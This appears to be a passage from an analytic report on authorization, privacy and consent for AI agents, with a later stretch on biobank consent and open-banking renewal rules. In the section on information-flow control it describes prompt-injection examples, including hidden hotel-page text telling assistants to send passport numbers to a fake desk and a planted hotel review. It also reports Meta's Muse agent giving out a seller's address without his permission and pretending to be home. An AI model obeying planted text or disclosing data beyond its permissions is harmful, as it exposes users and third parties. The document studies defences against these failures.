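South and colleagues write that the user should sign the delegation token, partly to ensure that they "knowingly granted" the listed privileges. A signature can't ensure that, because a user can sign a token without reading it. The signature shows only that someone with access to the user's key approved a particular text and that nobody has altered the text since.

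If the testers in Anthropic's coding study had signed a credential for each dangerous command they approved, those credentials would have passed every check in the chain. Security engineers value signatures partly because they make it hard for people to deny what they approved. But NIST points out that approval prompts stop serving this purpose when users click "allow" without thinking.

The user may also sign a credential that doesn't match their instructions, because software has to translate those instructions into the credential's limits. South and colleagues want users to review the translation, but admit that users may miss subtle errors. If the traveller says "$500 for flights" and the software writes "$500 per ticket", a trip with separate outbound and return tickets could cost $1,000. Every later company would enforce the wrong limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI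 Agents* presents it as an open question how to describe a task precisely enough for machines and in a form users can understand.

Signed records help the traveller most with limits they stated, such as the $1,200 cap, and least with matters they were never asked about. A signed mandate for a non-refundable flight makes it harder for the traveller to object, even if only a fare code indicated the cancellation terms.

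Keeping a copy of the approval screen with the mandate would make the evidence fairer. The traveller could then show that the screen never mentioned refunds, and a regulator could show the same screen to a few hundred people and ask what they thought they were agreeing to.

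## What happens to data after the first service

A traveller who changes their mind about the travel program can cancel its access token, which blocks further requests to the calendar, but the program still has the entries it already copied. The problem is worse with a passport number, which stays valid for years and is much harder to change than a password. Once a company has recorded the number, nobody can count or refuse its later uses, whereas an airline can refuse a one-payment credential that has already been used.

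Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, describes the same problem with credit cards in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026). An agent with access to a card account can take in the whole transaction history almost at once, and there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Changing a setting later may not help much either. Users of OpenAI's "dots", a set of always-on assistants, can stop them from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what an agent has already received. Permissions therefore need to be right before any data is shared.

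### Judging a flow by its context

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a way to decide which disclosures are acceptable. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) explains that the theory defines privacy as information moving in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy or individual control over information. The theory describes each flow by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type of information and terms of transfer, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal requirement. According to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), changing any of these creates a different flow, so someone has to reassess whether it is justified.

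Here are two flows from the trip, assuming the flight goes abroad:

| | Passport number to airline | Calendar to insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Travel program | Travel program |
| Recipient | Airline | Insurer |
| Subject | Traveller | Traveller, and everyone named in the entries |
| Type of information | Identity document | Appointments, including medical ones |
| Terms of transfer | For checking the passenger's documents | Shared to find free dates, then used to set a price |

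Travellers expect airlines to ask for a passport number, so the left-hand flow matches their expectations. The right-hand flow doesn't, but it would pass an access check if the program had a valid token for the calendar and the traveller had asked it to buy insurance.

Privacy law's concept of purpose only partly captures the difference between the two flows in the table. "Arranging the trip", for example, could cover both. *Beyond Disclosure* notes that purpose is narrower than the theory's account of actors, information types and terms.

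The theory works best where norms are well established, and few are established for a program that deals with an airline, a hotel and an insurer at once. Some travellers would want the insurer to know about a heart condition, because a policy bought without mentioning it might not pay out, but the insurer would still need only that fact and not the whole calendar.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a system that makes an agent assess its planned disclosures in these terms, and lists three typical ways that they go wrong. The agent may send more detail than the task needs, or put the information where too many people can see it, such as a calendar description or a group thread. It may also leave out a sensitive fact but include enough context for the recipient to work it out. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the fact itself would probably miss this kind of disclosure, such as the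 hotel dates and billing address that together reveal an empty house. The system has the agent simulate the consequences on the recipient's side before it acts, which seems sensible, but the result is still a model's guess.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control relies less on guessing, because software labels data by origin or sensitivity and enforces rules about where it may go. Two well-known versions for agents are Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) and Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Both teams mainly wanted to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

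CaMeL and FIDES can both split the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts what the task needs. The software stores the result in a variable that the planner can pass to a tool without reading its contents. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what tools return. A FIDES planner may read a variable's contents, but this restricts what it can do afterwards.

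CaMeL's rules are short Python functions. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes them, each one inspects a tool call and its inputs, then allows or denies it with a reason. A FIDES label has two parts, which record whether the data comes from a trusted source and who may read it. When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item was, and its permitted readers are those on both lists:

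readers(x and y combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before each tool call that matters, FIDES can apply two checks. The trust check requires that only trusted data led to the call. The reader check requires that everyone who will receive the information is on its list of permitted readers.

Suppose the traveller's passport number has the label "trusted; readers: traveller, airline", and the calendar has the label "trusted; readers: traveller, employer". If outgoing messages must pass both checks, the passport number moves through the plan like this:

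| Step | Who may read the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the passport number from the traveller's files | Traveller, airline | Allowed, since nothing leaves the program |
| Send the number to the airline | Traveller, airline | Allowed |
| Combine the number with calendar entries in an itinerary | Traveller | Allowed, since nothing leaves the program |
| Send the itinerary to the insurer | Traveller | Blocked |

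The program couldn't send the itinerary to the airline either, because the airline may not read the calendar.

Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling assistants to send passport numbers to a "verification desk". If the page stays in a variable, the planner never sees the instruction. Even if the planner read the page and tried to obey, its message to the desk would fail both checks. The checks don't depend on how a model interprets the text, so more persuasive wording wouldn't help the message pass.

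However, "trusted" means only that no outside text influenced the decision, not that the user wanted the action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a message out if it passes either check, so the planner could decide by itself to send the itinerary to the insurer, and the message would pass the trust check. Costa and colleagues reason that a disclosure made in a trusted context can be assumed intentional. That is reasonable for stopping attackers, but a planner that misunderstands the traveller can overshare without any attacker.

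FIDES also doesn't stop indirect leaks. Suppose the program finds a hospital appointment in the calendar and asks a specialist medical insurer for a quote, sending only the travel dates. The insurer never sees the calendar entry, but it can guess why it received the request.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. Using the model GPT-4o, an agent without defences fell for 152 attacks, while FIDES with its rules switched on fell for none. But it also completed fewer ordinary tasks:

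| Type of task | No defence | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 47.6% |

GPT-4o is an old model, and some of the failures happened because it mishandled variables. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Current models would probably do better, but the rules would still block some tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. The request "Book whichever hotel Ana recommends in her email" conflicts with the rules in the same way.

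CaMeL makes a similar trade-off. In tests for *Agent-Sentry* (2026), it blocked 99.3% of attacks, more than the two systems compared with it, but completed far fewer tasks than Agent-Sentry. Kolluri and colleagues say that defences of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES, reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, although the reduction for FIDES was larger on banking and Slack tasks with GPT-4o. CaMeL may also need longer plans when an agent operates a computer as a person would. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to such tasks, and the plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. A travel program that clicks through hotel websites would need plans of this kind.

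Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to the labelled systems. Real products usually ask a person before an agent does anything consequential, but in the tests the undefended agent acted freely, as if someone had approved every step, while the labelled agent got no approvals. A better measure is how often each agent has to interrupt the user. Their own agent, Prudentia, adds to FIDES a planner that takes the rules into account. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9. Since people stop reading prompts when they see too many, fewer prompts may be a greater benefit than blocking attacks.

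Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once rather than answer ten prompts. This saves time, but the approval covers every line of the email, including any the user skimmed.

Kolluri and colleagues considered a matching option for private data, where one approval would lift an item's restrictions. They left it out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and they prefer to ask about each disclosure. Nissenbaum's theory supports this choice, since permission to tell the airline something does not extend to the insurer.

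Labels also don't indicate whether permitted information is true. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested a related system that completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. The only attack that counted as a success planted a recommendation for hotel B in the reviews of hotel A. The agent correctly booked hotel A but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation, to the user. No rule forbade this, because public reviews may flow to the user.

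### Who writes the rules?

The passport example worked because the number already had a list of readers. Costa and colleagues assume that such labels exist or that software can infer them. They infer an email's readers from its sender and recipient addresses, for example, but acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely.

Someone also has to write the rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says existing work doesn't solve this problem, and mentions two possibilities: software could infer the rules from the user's request, or a company's system administrators could write them. The second option doesn't help a traveller, who has no system administrator. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that the rules have to change with each task, and that nothing guarantees a model will write rules that grant only the access needed or respect contextual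 integrity.

Even the short list "traveller, airline" could be incomplete. Hotels in Italy must register their guests' identity documents with the police, so a trip to Rome would require adding the hotel. Listing "travel companies" instead would avoid having to add the hotel, but it would be as broad as a saved rule that lets every insurer have the traveller's date of birth.

*CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL has no natural way to express rules about a whole run, such as a rule that something must eventually happen. "Delete the passport scan after the trip" is a rule of this kind, and probably one of the first a careful traveller would want.

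### After the data leaves the system

The airline receives the passport number without an enforceable label. FIDES can block the transfer to the airline, but it can't detect whether the airline passes the number to a fraud-screening firm. The airline could run its own labelling system, and the two companies could agree on what the labels mean, but the company running the travel program would have to trust the airline to enforce them. Once the airline has the number, the traveller depends on contracts, law and audits for protection.

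Under the GDPR, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The airline would normally be a controller and its cloud host a processor. The controller needs a legal basis for using the data, may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose, and must tell people which recipients, or at least which kinds of recipients, get their data. A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. It needs the controller's authorization to bring in another processor, must impose the same data-protection obligations on that company, and remains liable to the controller if that company fails to meet them.

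This is a legal version of attenuation, since no processor should receive more freedom than the one before it. But a processor that exceeds its instructions can carry on until someone notices, whereas a credential used beyond its limits is rejected immediately. A controller that has to erase someone's data must also tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This notice is the closest the traveller can get to recalling a passport number, and it works only if each company knows where it sent the number.

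A company's role isn't always clear. The travel program's terms might call its maker a processor that only follows the traveller's wishes. But if the company decides that insurers should see calendar entries, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use. Jenkins and colleagues argue that regulation already exists here, but it assigns duties to particular roles that don't map neatly onto a job that runs through many companies' models, tools and subagents. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that the mismatch is more fundamental, because the law relies on assumptions about consent and purpose that are hard to maintain when an agent creates its own workflow.

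Jenkins and colleagues point out that the logs an audit needs to trace an error can become a form of surveillance. A log that contains the passport number, for instance, is one more copy that someone could steal. They suggest keeping logs in layers, restricting who may see each layer, and deleting routine data sooner than evidence a regulator might need. In the trip example, the traveller could see whom to contact from the entry "passport number sent to airline, 14:02", which doesn't include the number itself.

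Data-protection authorities have begun to deal with agents. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads GDPR supervision of several global technology companies, published its *DPC statement on AI agents*. Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could read. The regulator told them that this would violate the GDPR, and they have committed not to do it. It also said that they may not train on sensitive data, such as health records, unless they comply fully with the law.

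These are substantial commitments, but the statement is about training and doesn't cover when a travel program may send a calendar entry to an insurer. The regulator says it and its European counterparts are still assessing other problems with agents.

### The Muse incident

Meta's agent Muse made a harmful disclosure within days of its launch in September 2026. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, Muse agreed on a price with a buyer named Usman and sent him Robb's address. Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Robb wasn't there and didn't know that anyone was coming, and Usman left after 20 minutes.

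Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. He says he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers, and that Muse also accepted low offers without asking him. When Sood (2026) reported the case in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them.

Both are plausible. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Muse was designed to ask before sensitive actions but go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user had already authorized. Meta's executives worried that too many requests would lead people to approve them without thinking. Someone who enters a pickup address presumably expects a buyer to see it eventually. A friend selling the keyboard for Robb might well have given out the address too, but would first have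 checked that Robb would be home.

In Nissenbaum's framework, the recipient and the type of information were roughly what Robb should have expected, but the terms of transfer were wrong. Sharing a seller's address for a pickup is ordinary if he has agreed to the pickup, but if he has never heard of it, a stranger turns up at his door at night.

Labels might have helped. A system like FIDES could have kept the address in a variable that only Robb could read. Muse could then have answered questions about the keyboard, but would have needed his approval to send the address, because a stranger's messages had led to the decision to send it. If someone had listed "buyers" as permitted readers, though, the address could have passed the reader check. Nobody had written the right rule, which was to let buyers read the address only after Robb had confirmed a time.

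Usman was also affected. He told the Guardian that he thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. He had not agreed to deal with an agent, and Robb could not have authorized that on Usman's behalf.

### Other people in an email thread

Suppose the traveller is going with two friends, and the agreed dates are somewhere in an email thread. In that thread one of the friends, Ana, explains that she can't travel the week before because she has chemotherapy. When the traveller lets the program read the thread, a company receives Ana's medical information. Ana was writing to two friends, who would usually keep such news private, and she has probably never heard of the program.

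The Data Protection Commission says in its statement that people who write to someone with an agent are unlikely to know that the agent could read their messages. Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Meta's 3.9 billion users could fill Muse's memory with details about their friends, family and contacts.

The traveller can't consent for Ana. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so the traveller may not need her consent to use the program, but the company that runs it isn't exempt. It needs its own legal basis, and health data requires a stricter one. The company may also have to tell Ana that it has her data, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Emailing everyone in its users' inboxes about its privacy practices would also be unpopular.

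Technical limits may protect Ana better than another consent request. FIDES would use the email addresses to label the thread as readable only by the three friends, so its reader check would block a message to the insurer even if the traveller had never considered the risk. But the label doesn't record whom the thread is about, so it would omit Ana's brother if she mentioned his illness without copying him in.

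Extracting less data in the first place is better. FIDES lets the planner restrict the quarantined model's output to a fixed form, such as a date or a yes/no answer. The planner would receive "12 to 14 May" and nothing about chemotherapy. The quarantined model would still have to read the whole thread, so Ana's privacy would depend on where that model runs and what its operator keeps.

### When the website refuses

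Businesses can object to agents too. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon didn't want the assistant in customers' accounts and won an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the federal law against hacking applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court treated the assistant as a tool, so the shopper, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

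The court also said the injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling had sent the case back to the lower court, so the dispute may not be over.

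So far, the user's permission has been enough to defeat Amazon's hacking claims. But it doesn't oblige Amazon to accept the agent, because Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. The court's reasoning may also put shoppers at more risk. If the shopper is the one accessing the site, the shopper is presumably also the one breaking its terms, which most shoppers won't have read.

The ruling may not help the travel program much. Comet runs on the user's computer, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The court held that this exchange alone doesn't amount to entering Amazon's servers. A travel program that connects to an airline from its own company's servers is in a weaker position. United Airlines, which bans agents from booking for customers, could receive a valid delegation credential and still refuse the booking.

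The screenshots also disclose information to Perplexity. If the shopper has ever sent a present through Amazon, a screenshot of the order page could show the recipient's name and home address. The ruling decided who was accessing Amazon's computers, not whether the shopper was entitled to share that address.

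## Changing or withdrawing consent: the biobank experiments

Biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for research, had to deal with long-lasting permissions well before AI agents existed. A donor gives a sample once, and researchers may use it for decades in studies that nobody planned when the donor agreed. A traveller who connects a calendar to a travel program is in a similar position, because the program may keep its access long after the trip. Several biobanks have let donors change their choices online, which provides some evidence of how often they do.

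Biobanks traditionally asked donors about every study. Dixon-Woods, Kocman and colleagues (2017), in *A qualitative study of participants’ views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*, point out that this is expensive, that contact details go out of date, and that a new request can upset donors or prompt them to leave. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, add that people who get too many requests may start answering them out of habit, and then their consent no longer protects them.

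### One new study under four kinds of consent

Suppose a woman gave blood to a heart-disease biobank in 2016. Ten years later, a drug company asks to use the samples to look for early signs of dementia. What happens next depends on the kind of consent the biobank uses:

| Kind of consent | How the biobank handles the request | If the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | It describes the study to her and asks | The company can't use her sample |
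| Broad | A committee decides whether the study fits what she agreed to in 2016 | The committee's decision stands |
| Dynamic | It tells her about the study through an online account, where she can change her earlier choices | Her earlier choices normally stand |
| Meta | It looks up how she wants to be consulted about commercial research | The company can use her sample if she chose "always allow", but not if she chose "ask always" |

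The boundaries between these kinds of consent are less clear in practice. A committee might decide that dementia is too far from heart disease, so that even a biobank with broad consent has to ask the donor. Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues also stress in *Dynamic Consent* (2017) that dynamic consent is a channel of communication that can carry other kinds of consent. For example, a donor could give broad consent through her account and later use the account to approve something the original form didn't cover.

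### What donors did with their accounts

The longest test comes from the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol study (CHRIS), which recruited 13,393 adults in a rural valley in northern Italy. They agreed to let the study store their samples for 30 years. They could choose whether to share their data with other researchers, whether to hear about findings that affected their own health, and what should happen to their samples if they died. They could later change these choices online or by telephone.

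In *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) report that 22 participants, about one in 600, changed a choice between 2011 and 2018. The most common change concerned whether to hear about health findings, and nine changes concerned data sharing. The median change came 18 days after the person first agreed, although one came after more than five years. So about half of the changes look more like second thoughts about the original decision than reactions to new research.

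People did use the options when they first saw them. More than 98% agreed to each kind of data sharing, but over 13% wanted the study to anonymise or destroy their data and samples if they died or lost the capacity to decide.

A more recent Australian pilot had even less success in getting people to return. Australian Genomics, a research organisation, built a platform called CTRL (for "control") and piloted it in a genetic study of heart conditions. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that recruiters offered it to 226 people when they joined the study, and 35 of them (15.5%) registered. Later emails to 474 people led another 56 to register.

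Of the 86 users whose visits the researchers could track, 78% logged in only once. In more than two years, nobody came back to change a choice. One person looked at the news page, and nobody opened the contact form.

Of the 91 people who registered, 58 (64%) asked to be notified every time the study shared their information for new research. When the sharing began, the study emailed 50 of them, including five who were emailed twice. None logged back in, either to change their permissions or to stop the emails.

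Haas and colleagues treat this as evidence against consent fatigue, since nobody asked for fewer messages. But people who delete the emails unread have no need to turn them off. Others may have read the emails, approved of the research and seen no reason to do anything. Login records can't distinguish between the two groups.

The low registration rate is weaker evidence against dynamic consent than it looks. Everyone had already consented to the main study, so CTRL was an optional extra, and some were dealing with a serious illness. Those who registered also made different choices. About 82% let universities use their data, but only 45% let commercial companies use it. The platform's answers started at "Not sure", unlike the pre-ticked boxes on some cookie banners, so these figures probably reflect people's own choices rather than a default.

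### A randomised trial of understanding

A consent platform that people never returned to could still be worthwhile if it helped them understand what they were agreeing to. Hersch, Butow and colleagues tested this in a pilot trial called CoGenT, reported in *Preparing patients for genomic testing in the era of precision oncology* (2026). They recruited 120 people with advanced or incurable cancer who had just agreed to genetic testing of their tumours. They randomly assigned some to use a platform that explained the testing in layers and answered common questions, while the others received no extra material.

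Of the patients in the platform group who completed the survey, 94% said they had learned something new and 94% said they would recommend the platform. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their knowledge, the quality of their consent or how conflicted they felt about the decision.

The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The patients had also already consented, and the researchers asked them to imagine using the platform for a future decision. Someone facing the real decision might read more carefully. Interviews also suggested that patients strongly wanted the test because it might identify a treatment, and more information may do little for people who have good reason to say yes anyway. Still, if 94% of people say they learned something but a comparison of knowledge finds no clear difference, satisfaction surveys are a poor way to judge whether consent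 is informed.

A stricter method is to test people before accepting their consent. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues describe the Harvard Personal Genome Project, which publishes volunteers' genetic and health data and requires them to pass an online exam about the risks before they join. An exam would be excessive for a hotel booking, but a travel program could ask the traveller one question before buying a non-refundable ticket, such as how much money they would get back if they cancelled.

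### Asking people how they want to be asked

Ploug and Holm tested meta consent with a smartphone app in Denmark. They invited 1,000 adults, of whom 221 completed the exercise. The app asked how researchers should get permission to use health data, with separate questions for different types of data and research. It also estimated how many requests a person's choices would produce and how far those choices would limit research. The answers for types of research were as follows:

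| Type of research | Never allow | Ask always | Ask rarely | Always allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1% | 30% | 24% | 45% |
| Danish | 2% | 36% | 24% | 38% |
| Private non-commercial | 2% | 51% | 24% | 24% |
| International | 3% | 55% | 21% | 21% |
| Private commercial | 4% | 62% | 19% | 15% |

"Ask rarely" meant broad consent to a category of research. Very few people refused anything outright, but twice as many wanted to decide case by case for company use of the data as for public research. Ploug and Holm suggest that many "ask always" answers may be a sign of scepticism, which could lead to refusals later.

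The answers also varied more by type of research than by type of data. The share of people who chose "ask always" ranged from 34% to 44% across types of data, such as patient records or samples, and from 30% to 62% across types of research. If this holds for agents, permission settings should let users choose who may receive their information, not only which accounts to connect. For example, a traveller may care more about whether an insurer can read their calendar than about whether the agent can.

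However, this was a test of the app and the answers had no practical effect, so choosing "ask always" didn't commit anyone to answering requests. People also spent a median of 30 seconds on the page with all five types of research. "Ask" was also popular in Yan's experiment with agents, where people chose it for most of their rules and then approved most of the overreach. The CTRL users who wanted notices and then didn't log in are another reason to doubt that people who ask to be consulted will pay attention when they are.

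But "ask always" has one advantage over a notice. Researchers can't use a donor's data if she ignores a request for specific consent, whereas the sharing continues if she ignores a CTRL notice.

### Satisfied, trusting or not paying attention?

Few people change their choices, perhaps because they are satisfied, trust the biobank to look after their interests, or have forgotten about it.

Focus groups provide direct evidence of satisfaction and trust. Wallace and Miola (2021), in *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*, held them with participants in EXCEED, an English health study of more than 10,000 people. The researchers expected participants to be enthusiastic about a dynamic consent platform. Participants liked several features, such as being able to update an address, but they were content with the broad consent they had given and saw no strong need for a change. One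 man said he couldn't tell whether a particular drug company was a good one, so he hoped the people running the study would judge that for him.

These people belonged to the study's own engagement group, so they were probably more loyal than most. Their trust also had limits. The same man worried that universities might come under different political pressures in five or ten years, and he wasn't giving permission for whatever the study's future managers might decide.

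The evidence that participants forget is at least as good. Dixon-Woods and colleagues interviewed 24 volunteers from Generation Scotland, a biobank with over 30,000 participants. The biobank had previously asked for new consent to send data and samples abroad, but 11 of the 24 didn't remember this request. Twenty-two could recall few specific details of their original consent. Some EXCEED participants also couldn't say what they had agreed to.

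Yet the Scottish volunteers were sure that the original process had been sound, reasoning that they would not have signed otherwise. This makes the three explanations hard to separate. People who trust an institution have less reason to remember the details, and anyone who has forgotten them has little to be dissatisfied with. Wiertz and Boldt note that this is a problem for broad consent, because the right to withdraw is supposed to keep an old agreement valid, but the silence of someone who has forgotten the agreement doesn't show that they still accept it.

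The CHRIS figure does little to show which explanation is right. The study was still recruiting throughout those years, so participants may have seen few new uses of their data to object to. Mascalzoni and colleagues expect that more people could change their choices as the study grows and shares more. CTRL is more informative because it notified people of specific new uses, although these were by universities and medical researchers, whom most participants had presumably already approved.

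A better test would involve a use that people dislike. In one of Dixon-Woods and colleagues' imaginary scenarios, researchers wanted to check a biobank's data against police records, and 17 of the 24 volunteers saw this as risky enough to require new consent. A biobank could announce a proposal of this kind before acting on it and count how many people responded. If hardly anyone did, inattention would be the most likely reason. (An ethics committee would have to approve the test first, of course.)

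### Is the option worth having if nobody uses it?

Defenders of dynamic consent say the number of changes is the wrong measure. In a 2014 survey, CHRIS participants valued being able to change their choices, even though almost none did. This is reasonable, since travellers who pay extra for a refundable hotel room benefit from being able to cancel, even though most never do.

Mascalzoni and colleagues also argue that dynamic consent can work only if researchers keep communicating with participants. CHRIS used its website, public meetings, newsletters and staff who spoke the local dialect. In 2018 its researchers were revising the policy on giving people their own genetic results, and they studied what participants wanted before rewriting the question. The new version let people choose separately about four types of result, each illustrated by a disease. Participants therefore influenced the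 study in a way that can't be measured by counting changed settings.

The option may also keep people in a study, because someone who no longer wants to share data with outside institutions can change that one setting instead of leaving. The platform also helped researchers quickly contact more than 4,000 people for a COVID-19 study. These are real benefits, but Mascalzoni and colleagues were describing their own project and did not compare it with a similar one that used broad consent.

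Critics think that broad consent with good governance works as well and costs less. According to Wallace and Miola's summary of the debate, these critics argue that people can autonomously choose to let others decide, and that asking about every study could make the choices seem trivial. Sheehan and colleagues also defend broad consent.

The Generation Scotland volunteers mostly wanted something in between. Twenty-one of the 24 emphasised getting the first consent right, and many liked tiered consent, a menu that would let them exclude some uses from the start. After that, they wanted a committee that included some participants to watch for changes. They wanted to be asked again only about studies that broke the terms of what Dixon-Woods and colleagues call the "cooperative bargain".

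It is hard to write down in advance what would break that bargain. Some volunteers thought heart researchers could move on to dementia without asking, because the aim was still to improve health. Others saw it as a different project. The volunteers disagreed about all eight scenarios, so a committee would need to use judgment and sometimes get it wrong.

Wiertz and Boldt argue that the right kind of consent depends on the setting. Broad consent is easier to accept where data security is strong, discrimination is illegal and the public can find out what research is under way. Where these protections are weak, people need more specific choices. This seems right, and it means that a biobank can sometimes help its donors more by improving its security than its consent form.

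European law is moving further towards institutional control. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in 2025. Its main obligations on reusing health data apply from 2029. National bodies will issue permits to researchers, who will have to work with the data in secure computing environments. For many large projects, patients will rely on these bodies instead of consenting to each study.

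Even with governance, the wording of consent still matters. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues cite LifeGene, a Swedish biobank that had recruited many people with broad consent before the data-protection authority temporarily suspended it. The authority thought the consent described the research too vaguely to meet forthcoming rules.

Current evidence suggests that a biobank with a good committee loses little by using broad or tiered consent, as long as people can still leave easily. Letting people adjust their choices online is a modest improvement that probably matters most if the biobank later does something controversial.

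Neither model solves the problem of data the biobank has already shared. A biobank can destroy a blood sample in its own freezer, but Phuyal and colleagues note that the GDPR gives no operational instructions for passing a withdrawal on to later users, or for applying it to combined datasets and AI models trained on the data. A donor who changes a setting may therefore stop future sharing without affecting the copies others already hold.

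### Renewing permission every 90 days

Biobanks usually keep a permission in force until the donor objects. But under the original UK rule for open banking, which lets people share their bank data with other companies' apps, an app lost its access after 90 days unless the customer renewed it. According to Finextra's *FCA’s amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect*, customers had to renew access for every app and every bank, using two security credentials each time.

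Many customers did not reauthenticate every 90 days, as the UK's open banking rule required. Duncan (2021), in *FCA 90-day rule change ‘huge win’ for Open Banking industry*, quoted industry feedback that the rule caused "high customer drop-out rates". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, concluded that the rule was holding back open banking because it "increases the likelihood of customers dropping off" (quoted in FStech, *UK watchdog scraps 90-day reauthentication rule for Open Banking*).

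The regulator relaxed the rule in November 2021 but kept renewal. Customers still have to prove their identity to the bank when they first connect an app. After that, the app must ask them every 90 days whether they want to continue, and they need only answer yes or no. The FCA's *PS21/19* (2021) gave apps up to four months after the rules came into force to begin reconfirming consent. Bird & Bird's *The FCA sets out final rule changes* notes that the regulator adopted its consultation proposals with few modifications.

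The industry treated the loss of customers as a drawback of the old rule, and for some customers it was. Someone who relied on a budgeting app and forgot to renew access would have been annoyed to find it out of date. But others had presumably stopped using the app months earlier, and for them the rule worked well because it ended access they no longer needed. The companies that complained about drop-out rates didn't separate the two groups, and they had an interest in keeping customers.

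In CHRIS, by comparison, about one person in 600 changed anything over several years. Bank customers may be less attached to their apps than volunteers are to medical research, and renewing with two credentials was a nuisance. But much of the gap probably arises because people who did nothing stayed in CHRIS and dropped out under the old banking rule. Neither result is therefore a good measure of how many people wanted to continue.

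The relaxed rule is easier to follow, but it makes users more likely to approve renewal without thinking. The company that asks for renewal is now the one that benefits if they agree.

Customers still had to renew bank connections every 90 days in February 2026, according to the property app August's *Why do I need to renew my bank connection every 90 days?* (2026). Some in the industry want a further review, according to Credit Connect's *FCA outlines new open finance measures*. HM Treasury also asks in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) whether the wider rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for payments that AI agents make. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services*.

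If agents had to renew consent every 90 days, a user with 15 connected services would get about 60 requests a year. It would be better to match the renewal to the task. The travel program's access to the calendar could end when the trip does, and the traveller could reconnect it for the next one. If the program keeps watching for cheaper fares in the background, it should periodically ask whether the traveller still wants this, because they may have forgotten that it's running. A program that reads the calendar only when the traveller asks it to plan something has less need to send reminders.

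### How far the comparison with agents goes

Agents have the same basic problem as biobanks: people give permission before anyone knows exactly how others will use it, then largely forget about it. The trials suggest that even a well-designed settings page won't do much to solve this. An AI company that offers one can't assume that users who don't change the settings agree with everything the agent does.

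Governance by committee is much harder to transfer to AI agents. At Generation Scotland, a committee reviews every application to use the data, and researchers can wait for its decision. A travel program might choose an insurer and send it the traveller's date of birth within seconds, usually with no independent body to consult. An automated reviewer is fast enough, but it isn't independent if the company that runs it also sells the agent.

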